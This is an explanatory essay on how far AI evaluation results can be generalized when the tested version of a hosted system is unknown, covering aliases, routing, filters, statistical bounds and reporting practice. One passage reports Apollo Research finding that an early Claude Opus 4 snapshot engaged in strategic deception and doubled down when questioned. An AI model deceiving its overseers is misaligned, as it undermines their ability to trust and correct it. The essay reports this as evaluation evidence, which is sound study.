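# Scoping claims about AI systems when the effective version is unknown: what an evaluation can and cannot support

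## What is being tested, and when is its version unknown?

To evaluate an AI language system, a tester sends it a fixed set of prompts, scores the answers and reports a figure, such as the share of harmful requests the system refuses. Most systems that people want to evaluate are hosted, meaning that they run on a company's computers and the tester reaches them over the internet under a name. The company can change what runs under that name, so the tester often cannot tell exactly which version produced the answers.

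Suppose a tester sends the same 500 prompts to a hosted system in March and April, using the same system name both times, and the refusal rate rises from 81 to 88 percent. The company may have retrained the system, rewritten the hidden instructions that precede every prompt, put a stricter filter in front of it, or moved the traffic to different hardware. A routine update may also have changed the tester's own software. Or nothing may have changed, and the gap may be due to chance, since these systems usually choose their words partly at random.

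The model is only the weights, the numbers that training produced. The served system is everything that shapes an answer: weights, instructions, filters, routing, tools, settings and the software that runs them. The effective version is the exact state of the served system when it answered. The tester wants to report on an effective version but at first knows only a name.

### The name in the request

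Names for AI systems differ in how precisely they identify a version. A product name such as GPT-5 covers a whole line of models. In *Silent Updates*, a study of what providers disclose after release, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) call this a family identifier and distinguish it from a snapshot identifier, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, which refers to one unchanging version. An alias is a name that the provider can point to different snapshots over time. People choose all three kinds of name. A content hash is a short string computed from the bytes of a file, so changing a single byte gives a different string.

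Abraham and Bucknall sampled nine providers and seven hosting companies and found only one, Replicate, that identifies each deployment by a content hash and keeps old deployments available. Even there, the caller relies on Replicate to run the file that matches the hash.

A model's name does not reliably show whether it is an alias or a snapshot. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that model, while claude-sonnet-4-6, which has the same format, is itself a snapshot. Anthropic's *Models overview* explained that aliases for older models typically moved to a new snapshot within a week of its release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists only one snapshot, the undated gpt-6-astra. Google gives two weeks' notice by email before it changes the model behind a "latest" alias, but says only that its stable models "usually don't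 change".

The best-documented moving alias is deepseek-chat, the name programmers used to access DeepSeek's general-purpose model. The name stayed the same across ten documented releases in nineteen months. DeepSeek then pointed it to an eleventh model before the name's announced shutdown in July 2026. The dates and scores below come from DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026).

| Date of entry | Model behind deepseek-chat | Before-and-after score, where DeepSeek gave one |
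|---|---|---|
| May 17, 2024 | V2-0517 | IFEval (following instructions): 63.9 to 77.6 |
| June 28, 2024 | V2-0628 | MATH: 55.0 to 71.0 |
| September 5, 2024 | V2.5 | ArenaHard (win rate): 68.3 to 76.3 |
| December 10, 2024 | V2.5-1210 | MATH-500: 74.8 to 82.8 |
| December 26, 2024 | V3 | none |
| March 24, 2025 | V3-0324 | AIME (competition mathematics): 39.6 to 59.4 |
| August 21, 2025 | V3.1 | none |
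| September 22, 2025 | V3.1-Terminus | none |
| September 29, 2025 | V3.2-Exp | none |
| December 1, 2025 | V3.2 | none |
| April 24, 2026 | V4-Flash | none |

The claim "deepseek-chat scores 40 percent on AIME" was about right in February 2025 and badly wrong in April, because DeepSeek had changed the model behind the name. DeepSeek published a version name and date for these updates, so a reader who knows the day of a test can usually look up the model, but the name alone leaves eleven candidates. Silent updates, by contrast, are changes that affect behaviour and that nobody has publicly tied to a named version and a date.

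A version number in a model's name does not reliably identify the version being tested either. On July 31, 2026, DeepSeek retrained the model behind deepseek-v4-flash, keeping its architecture and size. On September 10, it routed the same name to the newer V4.1 Flash.

### From the name to the answer

When a tester sends a request through an API, the interface by which a program calls the system, the provider's software first resolves the model name to a snapshot. Only the provider can change this step, and the caller sees at most a model name in the response. Schmalbach (2026), in *Model Routing as a Trust Problem*, surveyed the documentation of eight platforms and serving programs as it stood on April 29, 2026, and found no separate record of alias resolution for OpenAI's API and no general record of the resolved version for Anthropic's. When the response does include a dated name, that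 name is the provider's own claim, and Abraham and Bucknall found no public way to check it against the weights.

A router may then choose the region, the service tier, the hosting company or even the model that handles the request, under rules that the provider sets and the caller can sometimes narrow. The caller may see only some of these choices. In Schmalbach's survey, OpenAI's responses showed the service tier that had handled a request, which could be lower than the tier the caller had asked for. Amazon Bedrock's prompt router returned the name of the model it had picked. On Google's global endpoint, the caller could not control which region processed the request. Some services also send a request to a second model, called a fallback, when the requested model refuses it.

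The next component is the system prompt, the instructions placed ahead of the user's words. In a plain API call, the tester writes this text and can keep a copy. In a chat app, the provider writes it and can change it at any time without showing it to anyone. This is a good reason to report the surface, meaning how the tester reached the system. None of the seven chatbot providers in Abraham and Bucknall's sample disclosed which model snapshot their chatbot used.

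A classifier, which is a separate automated filter, may block a prompt before it reaches the model. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both got perfect scores of 1.00 on *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a safety benchmark, entirely because moderation filters blocked the prompts. The scores are evidence about those filters and provide almost no evidence about the weights. If either company had loosened its filter, its score could have dropped without any change to the weights. The provider or the host controls this layer. For example, Microsoft's Azure by default applies content filtering to OpenAI models that OpenAI's own API serves without it. A caller can sometimes see that a filter blocked a prompt, but not the filter's version or threshold.

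If the prompt gets through, the weights process it. Whoever serves the model controls the weights and can store them at lower numerical precision. This practice, called quantization, uses fewer bits for each number, which saves memory and time but can change the answers. Abraham and Bucknall found OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss-120b under the same name on two hosts, Together AI and Groq. Only Together AI stated the precision, a format called MXFP4.

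The software that runs the weights also changes. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), the company made GPT-5.2 about 40 percent faster in February 2026 by reworking this software, without changing the weights. On September 25, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, it fixed a bug in how they encoded images and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. Callers learned of these changes from a public notice and could not have detected them from the model names, which stayed the same.

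OpenAI offers one weak, indirect sign of such changes, a response field called system_fingerprint. According to OpenAI's *Advanced usage*, the field's value differs when the company has altered its configuration in ways that may affect outputs. But a developer's forum post, *AI model fingerprints are not unique*, reported up to half a dozen different values from a hundred consecutive identical calls, so a new value doesn't necessarily mean a new version.

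Settings govern how the model turns its calculations into text. Temperature and top_p control how much randomness the model uses to choose each word or piece of a word. Callers have traditionally set both, but GPT-6 Astra accepts no custom value for either. Reasoning effort controls how much intermediate work the model does before it answers. Callers can usually set it, and the provider's default applies if they don't. OpenAI set the default to medium for GPT-5, none for GPT-5.1 and medium again for GPT-5.5. If a tester leaves the effort unset and an alias moves between models with different defaults, the effort changes without any change to the tester's code.

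The model may also use tools such as web search. The caller enables search, the model decides whether a given prompt needs it, and in OpenAI's API the response shows that a search took place. The provider controls the search engine but not the web, so the material the model reads in April may differ from what it read in March even if the system hasn't changed.

A final filter may check the answer before the caller receives it. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI monitors agent work as it runs, and this monitoring can stop a conversation for review. In November 2026, DeepSeek introduced a check on both input and output that the caller turns on. When the check finds a risk, the response includes a refusal marker. This marker lets the tester distinguish the filter's refusals from the model's own. Without one, a refusal in ordinary prose could have come from either.

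Finally, the answer returns to the harness, the software that feeds tasks to the model, manages its context and tools, and collects its answers. The tester usually controls the harness and can record everything about it, but it can affect scores as much as a hidden layer can. In July 2026, DeepSeek reported a score of 54.4 for V4-Flash on a coding test called DeepSWE, using its own harness. In October, it reported 77.0 for an updated V4.1 Flash on version 1.1 of the test, using a harness called Mini-SWE-V2. The model, harness and test version all differ between the two scores. Some providers also run the harness themselves and can then change it too. If a hosted language model grades the answers, the grader is a second served system with its own name and layers.

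### Four ways of not knowing the version

"The version is unknown" can describe four quite different situations, and they call for different remedies.

Sometimes the snapshot is unknown. For example, OpenAI's alias chat-latest follows the model in ChatGPT. OpenAI announced six releases or updates of it between May and November 2026, giving dates but not naming the snapshots. Unlike a user of deepseek-chat, the tester cannot recover the model from the date. Good records still help. *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026) kept the time of each request, the raw output and the identifier the provider returned, where these were available. It treats any new call to a commercial model as a replication of the old one rather than an exact regeneration, because the alias may now point to a different model and the output is partly random.

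A tester may instead know the snapshot but not the system around it. Anthropic keeps the weights fixed for each model identifier but reserves the right to change the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic, and acknowledges that such changes occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour. On the same page, it promises not to update the "weights or configuration" of an existing identifier, so "configuration" must exclude some of what shapes an answer. Naming the snapshot removes much of the uncertainty about what was tested, but for a claim about refusals, the most important part may still be unknown because filters affect refusals so much.

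The version can also change during a test. DeepSeek replaced the model behind deepseek-chat on September 22, 2025 and again on September 29. A test that ran from September 20 to September 30 would have mixed answers from V3.1, V3.1-Terminus and V3.2-Exp, so its average score would not describe any one of them. The tester can separate the results afterwards if each answer has a timestamp and someone has published the dates of the changes.

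In the remaining case, the tester knows which version was tested, but it is unclear which version users get now. For example, someone who evaluated V4-Flash through DeepSeek's API in August 2026 can name the release they tested, but since September 10 the same request has gone to a different model. This change does not make the August result any less sound, but the result does not describe the system now offered under that name.

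These situations can occur together. The tester with the March and April scores may have used an alias, may know nothing about the filters behind it, and may be writing for readers who will use the system in June.

### When the tester runs the weights

The version is much easier to pin down with open weights, which anyone can download and run. The tester can compute a hash of the file, keep the file unchanged, and record the rest of the setup. For each local model, *Small Open-Weight Language Models for Crowd Decision-Making* (2026) lists the hash (which it calls a digest), the quantization, the serving program and its version, the graphics card, and the driver. The record also shows that the serving program and the driver changed between two parts of the study. For GPT-5.2, which the study reached through OpenAI's API, it lists only a dated identifier and two days in April.

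However, the hash has to come from the time of the test. The same study collected answers from one local model, Gemma 4 E4B, in April 2026 but captured its hash only at the end of July, and it states that this hash does not establish which weights ran in April. It captured the hashes of the other four models on that problem one day after their answers, which leaves much less doubt about which weights ran.

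A complete record of the version also doesn't guarantee that the model ran properly. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, warns that quantization, bugs in the serving software or a wrongly configured chat template (the format that turns a conversation into model input) can degrade a model, and that the risk is greatest when evaluators host it themselves. It recommends a small trial run and a comparison with published scores.

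A local result also does not carry over to a hosted copy of the same weights. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) ran eight models locally at temperature zero with a fixed random seed, and also tested six open-weight models through hosted services. The hosts control the chat template, the revision of the weights and the tokenizer (which splits text into the pieces a model reads), so the study treats the hosted runs as separate serving conditions.

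## What can a single dated evaluation support?

A tester who cannot identify the effective version still has the prompts, the answers and the time the answers arrived. How far the tester can generalize beyond these depends on what else the tester knows. In a hypothetical test on the afternoon of November 3, 2026, a tester sends 100 requests for harmful help, once each, to a provider's API under the alias assistant-latest. Two graders read the answers and agree that 12 are harmful. The provider does not disclose which snapshot the alias pointed to.

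The log alone supports little more than the claim that the system gave particular harmful answers. It might also be true that the system gives harmful answers 12 percent of the time, that the chat app is just as risky, or that the provider's latest training run went wrong. But these claims, like any stronger claim, each need a premise that the 100 answers do not supply.

### From one answer to a named cause

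| Claim | Extra premise it needs | Does the invented test supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| The system gave this harmful answer | The log is genuine, the request reached the named service, and the graders judged the answer correctly | Yes, if the tester kept the raw answers |
| It answered these prompts harmfully at a rate of about 12 percent that afternoon | The tester counted every request, including errors, and the system stayed the same throughout | Mostly, though an outsider can't rule out a change at 3 p.m. |
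| The rate is similar for a wider set of harmful requests | The 100 prompts are a fair sample of that wider set | Only if the tester drew them that way |
| The rate is similar in the provider's chat app | The app's weights, instructions, filters and settings match the API's in every way that matters here | No |
| The rate is similar today | Nothing that affects refusals has changed, or a repeat test gave a similar result | No |
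| The model has this tendency | The weights produced the rate, rather than the instructions, filters or routing around them | No |
| A particular change, such as new training, caused it | A comparison in which only that change differs | No, because there is no second measurement |

The table runs roughly from weak claims to strong ones, but the claims do not form a strict sequence, so each needs its own check. For example, a tester could support a claim about the chat app by sending it the same prompts that afternoon, while knowing nothing about the following week.

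The count and the rate are easy to confuse. "12 of 100 answers were harmful" is a count, and it would be true even if the provider had replaced the system halfway through the test. "The system answered harmfully at a rate of about 12 percent" is an estimate of the system's tendency. Because the system picks its words partly at random, an identical test an hour later might give 10 or 14 harmful answers. The newsletter essay *Version Drift* calls a result a dated observation when the tester states it with its time window, surface, configuration, test set and scoring method.

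Whether the result extends to a wider set of prompts depends on how the tester chose the 100. In its report AI 800-3, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from "generalized accuracy" on the wider range of questions they represent. If the tester drew the 100 prompts at random from a published set of 5,000, then 12 harmful answers support an estimate of about 7 to 20 percent for the whole set that afternoon. If the tester instead collected prompts that had drawn harmful answers from earlier systems, the figure probably overstates the rate for ordinary harmful requests, and no formula corrects for that selection.

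Harmful answers are also easier to interpret as evidence about the weights than refusals are. Each of the 12 harmful answers came from some model and got past any filters in place, so at least one model behind the alias could write such answers under those instructions. But a filter, rather than a model, may have caused some of the 88 refusals. If a classifier blocked 40 of the prompts before they reached the model, the model answered harmfully 12 times out of 60, and how it would have answered the other 40 is unknown. Without the classifier, the count could have been anywhere from 12 to 52. The 12 percent rate is therefore a fair description of the served system, but it may be far from the rate for the model alone.

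### One harmful answer, and none

Showing that a system did something takes much less evidence than showing that it does not do it. One authentic record establishes that the system gave a harmful answer. No finite test can establish that it gives no harmful answers, because that claim covers every untried prompt and every random variation in the answers. A test that finds no harmful answers can only set an upper bound on the failure rate.

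The usual ceiling comes from the rule of three. Suppose that each trial has the same chance p of a failure and that the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the chances in another. The probability of no failures in n trials is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

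Taking natural logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. With 100 trials and no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3 percent. Lowering it to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. A system that fails on 1 percent of requests would still pass all 100 trials 37 percent of the time.

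The same arithmetic applies to parts of a test. Suppose that 20 of the 100 invented prompts concerned weapons and that none of them drew a harmful answer. The system could still be failing on weapons prompts more often than its overall 12 percent, because the rule of three gives an upper 95 percent confidence limit of 15 percent for 20 trials (the exact formula gives 14). The result therefore doesn't support a claim that the system does not help with weapons.

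Trials can fail to be independent without anyone noticing. If a tester sends ten prompts ten times each and the system treats each prompt the same way every time, the hundred trials provide only ten independent pieces of evidence about prompts of that kind, and the upper bound is about 26 percent.

The bound also assumes that every trial tested the same system. Suppose the provider replaced the system after 60 of 100 clean trials. The upper bound is then about 5 percent for the old version, with 60 clean trials, and about 7 percent for the new one, with 40. The 3 percent figure still holds for the average failure rate across the 100 trials, but not for either version alone. If the tester doesn't know whether or when a change happened, the current version may have answered only the last prompt, and one clean trial leaves an upper bound of 95 percent. If the change came after the test, the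 new version has no trials, and the bound is 100 percent.

If the system changes after the test, a recorded failure, like a clean result, doesn't support a present-tense claim, because the new version may no longer fail in that way. But the record still shows that the system failed that way on November 3, whereas a clean result gives only an upper bound on the failure rate of a system that may no longer exist.

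### Why a failure does not cap a capability

Capability tests have a similar asymmetry. If a system solves a task under recorded conditions, the result sets a lower bound on its capability, provided the system did not guess the answer, look it up or see it in training. Failing the task does not set an upper bound, because the system may have failed for reasons that a different tester could remove.

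A model may do badly on an evaluation because the prompt was poor. NAAIMES warns that such a result reveals little about what the model could do with a suitable prompt, and recommends experiments in capability elicitation, which means finding the conditions that bring out a model's abilities. Safeguards can also hide a capability. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, points out that a model may appear to lack hazardous knowledge because its developer trained it to suppress that knowledge, while a determined attacker could still retrieve it.

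Removing a model's safeguards helps, but the test can still understate what the model can do. McCaslin and colleagues mention two tests on which an OpenAI model scored higher with its safety measures than without them, perhaps because the training that removes refusals also damages performance. Anthropic tested a "helpful-only" version of Claude Opus 4, trained without the usual safeguards. On one evaluation about influenza synthesis, it still found plans to give less detailed answers for safety reasons in around 2 percent of the model's reasoning transcripts.

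Sometimes a system fails a task because it returns no answer. ARC Prize, a nonprofit, runs ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI systems. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3, run at high reasoning effort, returned answers for only 37 of 100 tasks and got 82 percent of those right. Counting the missing tasks as wrong would give a score of about 30 percent, below the 41 percent that o3 reached at low effort. Most of the missing answers were time-outs or failed responses, so the lower score doesn't show that extra reasoning made the model less capable. The 82 percent isn't a reliable estimate either, because the easier tasks tended to return first. ARC Prize kept the high-effort runs off its leaderboard.

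A tester can report a failure usefully by describing the effort behind it, for example, "With this prompt, this tool set and ten attempts per task, the system solved none of the 40 tasks." Readers can then judge whether a better-equipped tester would have solved more.

### Results that did not carry over

The o3 scores also show that a result for one version may not hold for a later version with the same name. In December 2024, OpenAI invited ARC Prize to test a preview of o3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported 75.7 percent within the leaderboard's limit on computing cost, and 87.5 percent with 172 times as much computation. The model OpenAI released as o3 in April 2025 scored 41 percent at low reasoning effort and 53 percent at medium on the same 100-task evaluation set.

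Both sets of scores were accurate for the systems that ARC Prize tested, but it would have been wrong to quote 88 percent as the score of the o3 that customers could buy. It's also impossible to say which change lowered the scores, because ARC Prize lists five differences. OpenAI had released a different model, added image input, provided less computation for each answer and tuned the model for chat and products. It had also included 75 percent of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset in the preview's training, but did not train the released model directly on the puzzles. The label "low" described an amount of computation for the preview and a reasoning-effort setting for the released model. At medium effort, the released model returned only 93 of 100 answers, and ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong. On the day of the release, ARC Prize added a note at the top of its original post saying that the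 released o3 was not the version it had tested.

Apollo Research's test of Claude Opus 4 is a harder case, because nobody reran the test on the released model before launch. Anthropic hired Apollo, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, to examine an early snapshot. Apollo found that the snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied, and sometimes doubled down on the deception when questioned. Apollo advised against deploying the snapshot, even inside the company. Anthropic published these findings in the system card, the safety report issued with the Claude 4 models in May 2025.

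Anthropic attributed the findings largely, but not entirely, to the early snapshot's tendency to follow harmful system prompts. The company had mistakenly left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained such prompts, and correcting this took several kinds of additional training. In a separate test with system prompts for deceptive apps, such as one selling sham medical products, early snapshots complied in almost every case, while the final model complied at the much lower rate of earlier Claude models. Anthropic had no results for the final model on Apollo's own tests, but it believed, based on similar scenarios, that the final model would behave roughly like its other deployed models.

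"Claude Opus 4 is the most deceptive model that Apollo has tested" overstates the evidence, because Apollo tested an early snapshot that Anthropic then retrained. "The released model passed Apollo's tests" would overstate it too. The evidence supports a strong claim about the early snapshot and a plausible but indirect argument that retraining fixed most of the problem. Even for the early snapshot, the result does not extend to every kind of prompt. Most of Apollo's scenarios used system prompts that told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", and none used a typical prompt asking for a helpful, harmless and honest assistant.

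These two cases may be unusual. *The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same problem more systematically. It tested three successive generations of four open-weight model families (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma), giving every model the same 200 questions from each of five benchmarks covering truthfulness, fairness and safety. From one generation to the next, scores moved by an average of 8.0 percentage points, up or down. If the underlying accuracy had not changed, chance alone would have moved scores by about 2.2 points on average, under the paper's simplified statistical model.

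Scores fell in 19 of the 40 steps, so a drop was about as likely as not. Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, rose from 42.5 to 51.3 percent and then fell to 24.7. All five of Qwen's scores dropped from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5. Mistral's TruthfulQA score stayed between 50 and 51.2 percent across all three generations. Someone who assumed an old score still held would have been about right for Mistral and badly wrong for Qwen, with no way to tell which in advance.

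The benchmarks are the weak part of this audit. Four of the five are altered versions of the published tests, and the two safety benchmarks are rough substitutes. For example, XSTest is meant to catch needless refusals, but the audit's version asks the model a yes-or-no question about refusing and marks the answer against a label derived from the type of prompt. An 8-point change on such a test may not correspond to any change in how the model treats real users. The audit did not check whether a different 200 questions would have given different results, and it kept only totals, so nobody can compare the models question by question. All the models have 12 billion parameters or fewer and ran at reduced precision.

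Fan and colleagues acknowledge these limits and do not extend their numbers to larger models or commercial APIs. Their result also concerns generations with different public names, where most people would expect some change. It supports retesting every materially new release before reusing a score, but it does not show how much a hosted system changes while its name stays the same.

### Wording the result

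The table below gives three wordings of each conclusion from the invented test. The correct wordings assume that the tester drew the prompts at random from a published set of 5,000.

| Overclaimed | Correct | Needlessly weak |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant gives harmful answers 12 percent of the time. | On the afternoon of November 3, 2026, assistant-latest gave harmful answers through the API to 12 of 100 prompts, with one attempt each. | Some answers may have raised concerns. |
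| Twelve percent of all harmful requests succeed. | For the 5,000-prompt set, the estimated rate that afternoon is 7 to 20 percent. | The result applies to these 100 prompts and no others. |
| The assistant never helps with weapons. | None of the 20 weapons prompts drew a harmful answer. The true rate for such prompts in the set could still be as high as 14 percent. | The test provides no information about weapons. |
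| People who use the chat app face the same risk. | The tester used only the API. The app may have different instructions and filters, so it needs its own test. | API results are irrelevant to the app. |
| The assistant is unsafe. | The tester has not repeated the test since November 3, and the provider has not disclosed whether the alias has moved. | The result is a month old and no longer matters. |
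| The model's safety training is poor. | The served system let 12 harmful answers through. The test cannot separate the effect of the weights from that of the filters. | Nobody can know what produced the answers. |
| The October update made the assistant less safe. | The tester has no earlier run on these prompts, so the test cannot show whether the rate changed. | Changes in AI systems are impossible to measure. |

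The weak wordings are also errors, though writers often treat them as safe. The tester established that 12 specific answers were harmful, so "Some answers may have raised concerns" leaves out that finding and gives the provider nothing to check. "Irrelevant to the app" overclaims in the other direction. The API and the app may well share the same weights, so a bad API result is a good reason to test the app.

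The correct wordings use the past tense, give the count along with any percentage, and name the served system instead of the model. They also specify any missing premise, so a reader knows what further evidence is needed. Tense probably matters most, because "gives" presents a result from one afternoon as a lasting property.

A complete statement of the main result is short enough for an abstract or a press release. It could read: "Between 1 and 5 p.m. UTC on November 3, 2026, the alias assistant-latest gave harmful answers to 12 of 100 prompts sent through the provider's API with no system prompt and default settings. The tester drew the prompts at random from a published set of 5,000 and sent each one once. Two people graded every answer. The provider does not disclose which snapshot answered."

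### What the report must record

Guidance on reporting has grown quickly, but none of it exactly fits evaluations where the effective version is unknown. Under the 28 reporting criteria set out by McCaslin and colleagues, a developer should state which version it tested, whether it deployed that same version and, if not, roughly how the two differ in capability. A developer can provide this information, but an outside tester usually can't.

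*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) covers the circumstances of an evaluation: who carried it out, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, what interests were involved, and who reviewed the work. It scores 20 evaluation reports published from 2023 to 2025 on a scale from 0 to 2. The reports averaged 1.25 for describing what was evaluated, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for integrity, which includes how evaluators were chosen and paid.

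The official US guidance on automated benchmark evaluations is still provisional. NIST released the first public draft of AI 800-2 on January 30, 2026, and took comments until March 31. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. NAAIMES still cited the draft in July, and NIST appears not to have published a final version by early December. Meanwhile, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened a separate draft on another kind of evaluation, SP 2400-801, on November 24, with comments due by February 22.

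NAAIMES concentrates on capability tests. It leaves out safeguard testing, measurements of how likely a system is to behave in a certain way, and the interpretation of results. A test of whether a system gives harmful answers falls largely outside its scope. Its advice to define in advance exactly what the test measures still applies, because that definition limits what anyone can later claim.

For a hosted system whose version is unknown, these sources together suggest the following record:

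- **Time:** the start and end of the test with the time zone, and a timestamp for every answer.
- **Identity:** the provider, the surface, the name in the request and the name in the response, whether that name is an alias or a snapshot, and an explicit "not disclosed" where the provider gives no answer.
- **Configuration:** the system prompt, reasoning effort, sampling settings, length limits, tools and harness version. *Version Drift* suggests publishing a cryptographic hash of any instructions that must stay private, so that the tester can later prove what they were.
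- **Safeguards:** the filters known to be active, any attempts to get around them, and how many prompts drew a refusal or a block.
- **Prompts:** how many there were, where they came from, how the tester chose them, and at least one example with its answer.
- **Scoring:** the definition of a harmful answer, who or what applied it, and how often graders agreed. If a language model did the grading, its version belongs here too.
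- **Results:** counts as well as percentages, the number of attempts per prompt, the uncertainty, and the treatment of errors and missing answers. The tester should keep the raw answers.
- **Interests:** who paid for the test, and who gave the tester access and on what terms.
- **Shelf life:** the changes that would make the result out of date, and when the tester plans to repeat it. Staufer and colleagues call these changes obsolescence criteria and give substantial fine-tuning, changed components and a new deployment context as examples.

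Careful documentation does not fix a bad test, such as one with badly chosen prompts. But without the record's entries on time and identity, nobody can later establish which system produced the result, even if the provider eventually publishes its version history.

### Are narrow claims useless?

A hospital choosing an assistant for next year wants to know whether the system is safe, and might reasonably object that it does not care how an alias behaved on one afternoon in November.

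The broader claim that "12 percent of harmful requests succeed" would not help the hospital, because it rests on the same 100 answers as the narrow version and makes it less clear what to check. From the narrow version, the hospital can tell that it should ask the provider which snapshot it would receive and run the prompts on the surface its staff would use.

Narrow findings can also settle some questions by themselves. If a provider states that its system never gives instructions for making a weapon, one authentic answer containing such instructions refutes the statement. Engineers can start fixing a problem from a single reproducible example. A dated result also gives later tests a baseline that nobody can create once the old version is gone.

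The objection is partly right, because one evaluation cannot justify a year of use, however carefully its author words the conclusion. Justifying that takes either repeated tests or a fixed version with a promise of notice before anything changes.

### "We have updated the system since then"

A provider can answer almost any critical finding by saying that the system has changed. If that were enough to dismiss a finding, testers could never hold a provider accountable for one, because an update may take a day and an evaluation takes weeks.

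A later update does not refute a dated claim. If assistant-latest gave 12 harmful answers on November 3, that remains true after an update on November 20, and people who used the system in early November may have received similar answers. Questions of responsibility often depend on what the system did at the time.

The provider has shown that the system changed, which affects a claim about the present, but not that the system no longer behaves as the evaluation found. In the audit by Fan and colleagues, almost half the steps to a newer generation lowered the score, so newer versions are not reliably better, at least for small open models. The provider is in the best position to supply the missing evidence, because it knows what it changed and, if it has kept the old version, can run the same prompts on both and publish the results.

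Anthropic's response to Apollo's findings is an example of a partial answer. Anthropic named the problem, described a mistake that had contributed to it, explained the remedy and reported better behaviour in similar scenarios. That is far more informative than saying only that the model had changed, but it was not a rerun of Apollo's tests, as Anthropic acknowledged.

If an update is enough to invalidate an unfavourable result, it also invalidates the provider's favourable scores from launch day, and the provider should stop advertising them until it has measured them again. A provider that wants to keep its launch scores needs to argue that the update did not affect what they measured, and critics could then make the same argument about the unfavourable result.

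Testers can prepare for this reply by stating in their report which changes would make them withdraw the finding or retest it. They can then rerun the test when the provider announces such a change. They should also leave some of the prompts unpublished. Once a provider has seen the 100 prompts, it can block those particular requests without fixing the underlying weakness, and a second test with the same prompts would then appear to show an improvement. Unpublished prompts drawn from the same 5,000 would give a fairer comparison.

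## Can outsiders tell which version a published evaluation describes?

Most people judge a hosted system's safety by reading the provider's system card or a similar safety report rather than running their own tests. They assume that the report's figures apply to the system they are about to use. To justify that assumption, they need a chain of custody, which is a checkable link from the evaluated artifact to the system that answers users. Outsiders can often make a good guess at this link, but two audits of providers' public documentation found no developer that lets them confirm it.

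### What developers publish

The more detailed audit is the Silent Updates Scorecard, which Abraham and Bucknall published in August 2026. It covers nine companies that serve their own models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven hosts. The scorecard has 29 questions for the developers, on topics such as version names, changelogs and safety evaluations, and four more for the hosts. One author answered them using public documents and ordinary API access, and recorded more than 270 pieces of evidence with sources and dates. The other checked whether the evidence supported the scores but did not rescore the providers. Where all nine developers scored zero on a question, the pair searched for a counterexample.

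The table gives some of their results.

| What an outsider can find | Developers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| A versioned or dated identifier in the API | 9 |
| Documentation of a snapshot that users can pin | 5 |
| A central map from aliases to snapshots | 2 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 |
| Safety comparisons between successive versions | 6 |
| Changelog notes that flag safety-relevant changes | 2 |
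| A safety evaluation that names the exact snapshot tested | 1, in part |
| A usage policy for specific versions | 0 |
| A way to match an API response to the evaluation that describes it | 0 |

The developers averaged 16.4 points out of 37, ranging from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. Meta's API was partly behind a waiting list during the study, which may partly explain its low total. The individual rows are more informative than the totals, and they show that most of these companies test their models and publish the results, often at great length, but leave out the information needed to tell which version was tested.

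Six of the seven hosts met three of the four criteria, and Fireworks AI met two. A host can also serve a different model from the one requested. Groq, for example, automatically sends requests for some older Llama models to newer variants.

A zero on the scorecard means that Abraham and Bucknall found no public evidence, so a company that scores zero may still keep an internal record of every snapshot it tested. Relying on a single rater is a weakness because nobody knows how far a second rater would have agreed, but most of the rows above concern yes-or-no facts that readers can check against the published evidence.

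### Following an evaluation to the API

Abraham and Bucknall checked whether the most recent public safety evaluation from each of nine developers had a complete chain of custody. This required that the evaluation give a unique identifier for the tested artifact, that customers could still call that identifier, and that the method was clear enough for an outsider to repeat the test. They found that none of the nine evaluations met all three conditions.

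Even a good identifier stops being useful when the developer retires the model. Anthropic removed Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on April 20, 2026, while Amazon Bedrock listed it until September 10. An auditor in June could still have tested a copy, but only through another company's serving setup.

Even when a developer publishes a great deal, outsiders can be unable to tell which version an evaluation describes. OpenAI's forty-page system card for GPT-5 gives safety scores by category for several variants. It calls the tested systems gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, but the API lists dated snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and the card doesn't specify which snapshot produced which results. An auditor who wanted to check a score could guess that it came from that snapshot, because GPT-5 launched on August 7, 2025. But if a rerun gave a different score, the auditor couldn't tell whether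 OpenAI's figure was wrong or the rerun had tested a different snapshot.

OpenAI's usage policies cover its whole service, so the auditor also can't establish which revision applied to the tested system or whether that revision still applies. The rerun might also breach OpenAI's terms, which restrict benchmarking for competing systems. Abraham and Bucknall count six of the nine developers as having terms that could prevent outside testing. Cohere's terms mention benchmarking, while the other five have broader clauses about competing products that could plausibly cover it. In July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause, and press reports at the time listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns.

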